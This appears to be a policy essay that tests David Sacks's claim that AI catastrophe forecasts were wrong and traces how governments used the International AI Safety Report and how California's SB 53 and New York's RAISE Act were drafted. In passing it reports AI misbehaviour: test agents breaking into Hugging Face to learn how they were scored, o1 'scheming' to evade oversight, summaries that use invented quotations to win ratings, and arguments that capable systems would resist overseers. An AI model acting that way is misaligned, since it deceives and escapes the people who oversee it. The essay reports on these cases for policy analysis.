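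So the forecast was noticeably too fast. At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A delay of a year or two does little to support a policy that assumes no take-off at all.

The authors had also chosen a title that was easy to misread, and readers who knew only the title could fairly have taken 2027 as a firm date. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true because a forecaster may think one year more likely than any other and still put more than half of the probability after it.

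### The replies to Sacks and Cowen

Cowen's endorsement was narrower than its headline. He was "quite pleased" with GPT-5, but thought it suggested that the extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian", were wrong. He called the replies under Sacks's post unconvincing, without saying why. An ordinary improvement is some evidence against explosive progress, but how much depends on whether GPT-5 was a fair measure of what developers could do.

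Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* blamed the disappointment largely on the name. It argued that OpenAI should have saved "GPT-5" for one of the larger models it had on the way. OpenAI had also released several models since GPT-4, including o3 only four months earlier, so users compared GPT-5 with a recent model and saw a small improvement. The improvement over GPT-4, which was more than two years old, was large. The article also pointed to rapid progress on a time-horizon graph from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The graph shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The article warned that policymakers would now treat preparation as less urgent, and Krishnan's remarks soon gave grounds for that concern.

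Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up or slowed down by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This undermines the claim, made by others, that GPT-5 was a sign that AI had stalled. It does not contradict Sacks outright, since he had acknowledged "strong improvement" in models.

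Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* noted that early leaders in technology often lose to a company founded later, as the first search engines lost to Google. The number of strong competitors in one month is therefore a poor guide to the number later.

### Misuse and loss of control in a close race

Sacks's evidence counts most against a future in which one company or system has power over everyone else. He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and having several strong companies makes that harder.

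Having more developers near the frontier raises the risk of misuse, however, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. If each of five developers independently had a 2% chance of releasing a model that would provide such help in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Sacks also expected open-source models to offer 80% to 90% of the best models' capability at 10% to 20% of the cost, and he wanted more American companies to publish them. Such models would benefit customers, but a developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it.

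Competition could reduce the risk of losing control of AI if rival systems could detect or contain one that went wrong. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions". This balance protects people only if the humans remain in charge of their own systems. Developers also use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect several systems at once. Sacks argued that American companies had to avoid delays while China was only months behind. If so, companies months apart from one another face the same pressure to cut safety tests short.

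His point about specialisation also has a gap, because a model that is excellent at programming and ordinary at everything else could still speed up AI research. In *AI 2027*, the take-off begins with coding.

The claim about objectives is technically true. Developers choose the objective function, which is the quantity that training increases, such as the number of correct answers. But stories of AI disaster usually start from an objective that people chose. Srinivasan's joke about an AGI "that will turn us all into paperclips" refers to Bostrom's example of a system whose makers tell it to produce paperclips, and which consumes the world's resources to do so. An AI agent can also adopt a harmful intermediate goal to reach a harmless one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, though OpenAI had not asked them to. METR concluded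 that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

### The claim that donors created public fear

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Sacks blamed many Americans' continuing distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of wealthy donors whose "propaganda money" had shaped the debate. This time he cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. She put the total at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation, as by far the largest donor.

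Sacks therefore had a source for the money's existence, but his only evidence of its effect on the public was the survey comparison he later repeated in Davos, in which Chinese respondents were far more optimistic about AI than Americans. The two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could explain the gap. To isolate the campaigns' effect, he needed to compare opinion before and after them, or between people who had and had not seen them. Not all of the $1 billion went to campaigning, either. Weiss-Blatt's figure includes money to study existential risk, and Open Philanthropy also funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

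Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors had manufactured the public's fear, the public would presumably fear the same things. Adelstein also thought the groups were more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made them sound. Open Philanthropy answered that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders of both parties recognised the risks.

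Weiss-Blatt's research is useful for finding out who pays for a report or a campaign, but the danger would be just as large even if donors had created all of the public's fear. Sacks continued the argument in January 2026, when, according to Bove, he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury".

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the world was seeing "the opposite" of a model that improves itself. Fifteen months later, METR found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. From August to October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified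 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement was an index that combined many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

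The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Tasks with clear answers are also easier for AI than much real work. The biggest difficulty is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore check only the general direction of the finding, not the 80% figure.

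A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why it implies a much larger change in researchers' work. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If each supplied half of the original pace and only the methods sped up, their contribution must triple for the total to double.
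2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace.

Cotra estimated a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, and settled on about ten after the third. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. In July her colleague Kwa (2026) had inferred from the amount of code Anthropic produced that its researchers' output had more than doubled, although others at METR disagreed with him.

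Anthropic crosses its formal threshold for such an acceleration if it sees AI double the pace of progress or expects it to. Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold. On 10 November Anthropic agreed in a filing to American securities regulators, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

None of this was a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's judgement that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. An official who said in 2025 that the models of the day were not about to destroy the world would have been correct. The acceleration is relevant to Sacks's broader claim, because AI that speeds up AI research is what would drive the rapid take-off he had ruled out.

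### How forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its dates later before it moved them earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) shortened the forecasts, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed them only slightly, and the group then made a large change in November. The table uses different milestones, and AI that replaces programmers should arrive before AI that replaces the best researchers.

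| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding by 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automation of coding by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors think this will probably happen in 2027 |

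In early 2026, an official could fairly have said that the best-known doomers had lengthened their own forecasts. By the end of the year, officials could no longer fairly say this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by then. They also saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though they urged companies and governments to slow it.

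Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected more revisions, including a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz put the chance of having an AI in 2027 that could replace the best researchers at a little under 50%, and he worried that some people were overreacting.

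These revisions are not independent of one another. Lifland and his co-authors named METR's report as their biggest source, and Mowshowitz described the other revisions as reactions to it. If METR misjudged one company, many of the new dates are too early.

A longer record supports the same conclusion without relying on that report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results, and published his comparison two weeks before METR's. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, with a computer-checked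 proof. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and Todd ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. His comparison covers AI's capabilities and revenue, so it cannot show whether warnings about harm were also right.

### Which of Sacks's claims still hold

Sacks's scepticism about job losses has held up reasonably well. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, countered at the time with a survey in which layoffs rose 140% in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence, particularly when employers supply the reasons. In October 2026 Todd still saw no large effect on employment or GDP. Sacks's description of AI as a tool that needs constant prompting and checking is less accurate now that agents can work on some tasks for long periods with little human help.

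Sacks observed in 2025 that no company was far ahead of its competitors, and this is still true. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, but neither had taken the whole market. In early December the best downloadable model, from China's Moonshot, was about three months behind the best proprietary models.

Whether this lasts depends on how evenly the acceleration spreads. If one developer doubles its pace while a rival stays at the old one, the gap between them grows each year by what used to be a year's progress. If all of them speed up together, they may stay close, but everyone has less time to test each model. METR's lower estimate for the industry as a whole could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offered two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'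 models.

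## How national governments received the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, written at the request of governments, gave a detailed account of what experts thought. Officials rarely disputed it. They praised it as an example of cooperation, and most then made AI policy without citing its findings. When David Sacks declared in August 2025 that the doomers had been wrong, the report had been public for six months, and he did not name the experts he meant.

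### How Bengio's group wrote the report

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed in November 2023 to support a shared review of the science. Britain commissioned the review and published its rules three months later in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. Each country invited to Bletchley could nominate one person to an advisory panel, as could the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The panel commented on drafts, and Bengio decided when its members could not agree. Anyone who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

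In the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, ministers compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so their governments cannot easily disown the findings. Bengio's panel, by contrast, only gave advice, and its report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. This arrangement protected the writers from political pressure, but it also let a government support the project without accepting any of the findings.

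The rules of the International AI Safety Report, the main review of catastrophic risk, barred policy recommendations. Bengio's group wrote that policymakers must choose how to balance opportunity against risk, and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. The experts left AI's benefits, including economic growth, out of their scope, although they called those benefits vast. They also did not examine how regulation affects the speed of development. Since the growth forecasts that ministers quoted also left out catastrophe, a government that wanted to compare growth with catastrophic risk had to do so itself.

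The report's contributors held very different views. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", was one of the writers. The senior advisers included his co-author Arvind Narayanan; Daron Acemoglu, who made the low estimate of AI's effect on productivity; and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn about losing control of AI.

### What the experts found

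The experts described how AI had recently gained abilities that could be misused, though these were still limited. AI systems had found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own, and with human help had discovered an unknown one in widely used software. The experts considered it unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more, a more cautious judgement than the White House's later claim that defenders "can stay ahead". In tests of planning for biological weapons, one system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access, and its developer raised its own risk rating from "low" to "medium". Making such a weapon would still take considerable resources and skill. Much of the relevant research is classified, so the experts could not assess the danger fully.

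Among malfunctions, the International AI Safety Report considered false answers and bias well established. Loss of control was the most disputed risk, though there was agreement that the systems of the time could not cause it. The report said that AI would need abilities far beyond those of existing systems and would have to use them against human control.

There was some evidence on both points. OpenAI had tested its o1 model, or paid others to test it, for ten relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion and copying itself. One outside group concluded that o1 could do simple "scheming", which means finding ways to reach a goal by evading oversight. The way developers train future systems partly determines whether those systems would use such abilities. In one experiment, people with little time rated a system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write more convincing but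 less accurate summaries, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin had always been in the same place, so the system learned to go there and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

Some researchers also use mathematical models to argue that a very capable system that had learned the wrong goal would tend to resist its overseers, because most goals are easier to reach when nobody can interfere. The experts warned of significant limits to what anyone can infer from these models. They reported that some in their field thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

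Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI would advance. The experts thought AI was unlikely to gain the necessary abilities within several years unless it advanced extremely fast, in which case they could not rule it out. An official who believed in 2025 that progress was slowing therefore had some support for setting the risk aside for a while. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by late 2026 weakens that support.

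The systemic risks ranged from job losses to the growing dependence of much of the world on the few countries that develop AI. The experts also said that governments may do less about risk when they see a conflict between safety and international competition. Sacks and Krishnan based their argument on that conflict later in the year.

### Two ways to quote the evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report had warned that governments must often act on AI before they have much evidence. It noted that risks can arrive quickly. For example, cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk arrives, the less time there is to react and the more valuable preparation becomes.

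The International AI Safety Report describes a dilemma in which early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting could "make mitigation impossible". A minister can accurately quote the first half to oppose new rules or the second half to support them, but either quotation would be misleading on its own.

The British government came closest to using the dilemma, and it acknowledged both of its risks. Lord Leong, who speaks for the government on AI in the House of Lords, said in a debate on 8 January 2026 that without a shared scientific understanding, "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation" (recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026). He did not name Bengio's report and may have arrived at the point independently. He used the point to argue for research and international cooperation, not for or against any particular law.

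Others took one side of the report's argument without quoting it. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted CAISI to "demonstrable risks", which amounts to waiting for strong evidence. Bengio, speaking for himself when he presented the report in Paris, took the opposite side and said, "Without government intervention, I don't know how we're going to get through this," according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

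The experts described two approaches that might reduce the dilemma. A government or company can decide in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Both approaches need information that the developers hold, and the experts found that companies often share little of it before a release. Requiring developers to report test results would hardly delay a release, so it would help a government whether it worries more about acting too early or too late.

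### The Paris summit

Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, the British and French ministers for AI, wrote in a joint foreword that the report would lay the foundation for important discussions in Paris. They added, "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety."

The summit's organisers gave the report little prominence. Bengio presented it at a Paris university on 6 February, four days before the leaders' summit opened. He presented it again on the summit's second day, at a separate conference organised by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) with Microsoft and other partners. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, complained that discussion of the report took place in "a back room" and that other groups had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science,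 not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Safety was still actively discussed at the hundred or so side events, and *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, described Bengio as "omnipresent" at them.

About 60 countries and regional bodies signed the closing statement, including China, India, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the EU. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada does not mention the International AI Safety Report. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", but did not mention biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. They also committed to a new scientific panel on AI at the United Nations, although they already had a finished scientific report.

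The British government said it refused to sign the declaration because the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The report could have supported this objection. Bengio's group had published evidence on cyberattack and biological weapons thirteen days earlier, but the government did not cite it then. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the explanation in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords and did not cite the evidence either. She added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

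The United States reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. The two governments seem to have had different reasons. When asked whether Britain was following the US, the Prime Minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The statement did not endorse the report, so refusing to sign it did not amount to rejecting the report.

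### The American government's nominees

The Trump administration kept the US seat on Bengio's expert panel for at least its first five months. On 4 July 2025, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, held the seat. The panel's tasks included promoting the report's findings in members' own countries. The White House published the US Action Plan on 23 July, and none of the plan's 30 footnotes refers to the report.

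Warren's seat does not show that anyone in her department raised the report while the plan was being drafted. The White House could have used the experts' findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons to support its own warnings without accepting their view on loss of control.

### What British ministers told Parliament

Kyle (2025) sent the report to the House of Commons science committee on the day of publication. He began his letter with the government's growth plan and its "decade of national renewal", then described the report as a scientific evidence base for policymakers. The following month he made more substantial use of the report in a statement to Parliament, citing it on dangers that come from the models themselves.

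UK ministers mostly left the report out of their later answers about AI risk. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to raise awareness of AI's risks. Feryal Clark, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed the National Security Strategy, an official analysis of long-term risks and the AI Security Institute. Asked in December about AI that might evade human control, her successor, Kanishka Narayan, said that many experts took the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention", but he did not name any of them.

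For the January debate, the House of Lords Library, which prepares impartial briefings for members, relied on the report to explain two ways of losing control of AI. In the passive version, people stop supervising AI because they trust it too much or because its decisions are too fast to follow. In the active version, AI systems undermine the people who supervise them. Replying to the debate, Leong cited the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 frontier models, and its fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave much the same answer three weeks later (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

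Bengio's group published its second full report on 3 February 2026. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that AI's abilities were improving faster than the experts had anticipated, and asked whether the government would set up a group of experts to study the consequences, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Leong again described the institute's tests, but did not mention the report or answer his question about a new group. Leong also said the institute had run more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months", although in January he had given a similar number as the total so far.

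Ministers had a reasonable motive for preferring their own institute, which can examine models that did not exist when Bengio's group was writing. But its tests measure what a particular model can do, so Parliament cannot learn from them how widely experts disagree about what will happen next, which is what Tarassenko wanted a group to study. The report had not led to a law either. The government had promised legislation on the most powerful models but had published no bill by December 2025, and Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told the science committee that she was thinking of "specific areas" instead of one large bill.

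### Citations elsewhere

Other governments had more connections to the report than citations of it in their documents. Balaraman Ravindran, India's member of the report's expert panel, also chaired the committee that wrote India's guidelines. That may help explain why the guidelines name loss of control, although the committee cited RAND for that risk. New Zealand's member, Gill Jolly, worked for MBIE, which later published a national strategy that does not include catastrophic risk.

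Australia gave the report more publicity. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), which presents the report to the public and names the Australians who contributed. But the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 mentions the report only as an example of cooperation. Australia had also left its seat on the panel empty for part of that year.

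The report had a clearer influence on researchers. The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research that more than 100 participants drew up after a conference in April 2025, explicitly builds on it. In the EU, the report's influence came through Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to his report, who each chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers to assess the risks of biological and other weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The report had covered all four, but many other sources had too, so the overlap alone does not show where the drafters got their list.

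| Who cited the report | Claim or purpose | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle, letter to a Commons committee, January 2025 | People can enjoy AI's benefits safely only if someone manages its risks | None |
| Kyle, statement to Parliament, February 2025 | Danger could come from the models themselves | Confirmed that the AI Security Institute would keep working on such risks |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Starting point for research priorities | Guidance for researchers, binding on no government |
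| Australian Government, December 2025 | An example of international cooperation | None on its rules for AI |
| House of Lords Library, for a debate in January 2026 | How people could lose control of AI, and that current systems cannot cause it | Informed peers, but the minister replied without naming the report |
| Lord Tarassenko, February 2026 | AI is improving faster than expected | The minister did not take up his proposal |

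Only Kyle's February statement connects a finding to something a government did, and in that case the institute was already doing the work.

### The updates and the second report

AI advanced too quickly for a yearly report to stay current. Bengio's group stopped collecting evidence on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that beat many human experts on some difficult tests. Bengio had to add a note that AI had become more capable since the experts finished writing.

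In autumn 2025 the group began publishing shorter updates between the main reports. The first, on 15 October, covered new AI abilities and their implications for risk (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The House of Lords Library cited this update for the view that AI still could not undermine human control. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risk (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

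The second full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in Delhi. It found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that methods for managing them had improved but were still insufficient. It also restated the evidence dilemma, keeping the warning about waiting but changing the one about acting too early. The 2025 report had said only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while the executive summary of the 2026 report warned that governments that act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions". The new wording takes more account of a common objection to regulation, that a bad rule can be hard to remove.

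The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, Bengio confirmed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. That was only one country fewer than in 2025, and Britain and China both stayed, but the United States is home to most of the leading developers and its government has the most power over them. In PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British AI minister welcomed the report as a "strong scientific evidence-base", a warmer response than Leong gave in the Lords.

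Governments now have a second source of advice. The UN panel that the Paris signatories had supported issued its first report in 2026, in time for a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel gives more countries a voice, but a government that dislikes one report can wait for the other.

### Criticism of the report and the replies

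At the Paris summit, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain criticised the report's length, suggesting the abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), according to a summary by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The ITU also described the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's practical approach to safety, which favoured "tools not rules". The report's shorter updates address the complaint about length. The other criticism is weaker, because much of the report is about technical tools and none of it proposes a rule.

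Bengio's own opinions gave critics a better argument. At the Paris presentation he called for heavier regulation and said his greatest fear was that humanity "could disappear within 10 years". Free Malaysia Today then wrote in a picture caption that the report itself had "pushed for tighter regulations". The report had not done so, but the mistake was easy to make because the chairman presented a neutral review and his personal views at the same event. Since he also had the final say on the wording, a sceptical minister could reasonably ask whether his fears had influenced it. The text suggests that they did not dominate, since it describes loss of control as hypothetical, says that existing systems cannot cause it, and includes the views of experts who find it implausible.

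The quality of the evidence is a more serious problem. Some sources had not been peer reviewed, and some of the most important tests came from developers or groups they had hired. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were also among the companies that reviewed drafts. The experts defended using unreviewed work by saying that the field moves too fast to wait for journals, and they set criteria for quality, such as whether a study discusses its limitations. They had few alternatives to the developers' results because outsiders seldom get enough access to run equivalent tests.

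The International AI Safety Report also gives no estimate of how many experts held each view of loss of control. "Some consider it implausible" could describe a tenth of the field or half of it, so officials could choose whichever group suited them and still claim expert support. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers shows that such opinions can be measured. Bengio's group anticipated this kind of complaint in the introduction, writing that a consensus was still forming and that they could offer only a snapshot of it. That is a fair description of the science in January 2025, but a count of opinions would have made the report harder to misuse.

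## How California and New York used the same evidence to regulate

California put some of the International AI Safety Report's findings into law, while most national governments praised the report but made AI policy without it. Scholars advising Governor Gavin Newsom cited the report and developers' own test results to argue for more disclosure about dangerous models, and the state adopted much of their advice in September 2025. New York passed a similar law. Trump tried to override state AI laws because of the burden on companies, without addressing the evidence of risk.

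### The scholars' report to Newsom

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on powerful AI models, and asked three scholars for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025, five weeks before the US Action Plan. The report took no position on any particular bill. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, leading figures on opposite sides of the debate about catastrophic risk, both reviewed a draft.

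The group relied on the International AI Safety Report for the state of the science. It quoted both halves of the report's evidence dilemma and proposed a partial solution. If the evidence is thin, a government can start with rules that produce more of it, such as rules requiring disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. But these rules don't stop a dangerous release, so the evidence could still come too late.

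Bommasani and colleagues separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams and biased software, from those with unclear but growing evidence, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine.

The group used system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, to update its account of the science. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all described models at or near their own warning levels for weapons or cyberattacks. The group concluded that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft. These system cards were public before the White House released the US Action Plan in July, but the plan cites none of them.

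### Tobacco, oil and "trust but verify"

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that a state should draw on developers' expertise, because they know their models best, but that outsiders should check what developers say. It supported the case for outside checks with two historical examples of companies that had known about a danger and played it down.

Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public the companies stressed uncertainty, and as one executive put it, "Doubt is our product." They also lobbied against strong warnings, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on each packet. Lawsuits eventually made the companies' evidence public and ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

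The energy case is closer to AI because the evidence was a forecast. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by 25% by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while publicly treating such projections as speculative. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set "demonstrable risks" as the standard for CAISI. A government that had acted only on such risks would have set those models aside.

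Bommasani and colleagues said they did not mean that AI companies had the same motives. The comparison is also limited because both dangers turned out to be real, so the cases cannot show how often early warnings are false. And AI developers publish alarming results about their own products, which the tobacco companies did not. But the histories support the narrower claim that a company with money at stake should not be the only judge of its product's safety.

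### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In the law's opening findings, legislators cited the California Report and named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as possible catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The group had listed the same three dangers in almost the same words, drawing on Bengio's report. This evidence counts as a cited source on the four-grade scale, and readers can trace it from the statute to the research.

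The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
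- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes loss of control, which the White House and Clifford had left out. It excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, in line with the scholars' advice on marginal risk. The definition may not cover an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step, because the model would be acting under human supervision.

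SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what precautions they take. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, and can do so in its system card. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

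California does not set a safety standard, so developers write their own in a framework, and a company that breaks a promise in its framework now breaks the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to publish promised assessments, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

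The law relies more on developers' own reports than on verification. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but no independent auditor has to check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who reports a problem may not be protected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments.

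### What California dropped

Wiener had also written SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, reports that critics thought the bill too broad and badly matched to actual risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, include a way to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors every year. SB 53 has none of these requirements. The table compares the two bills with New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendments.

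| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
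| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Replaced by the amended version | Takes effect in January 2027 |

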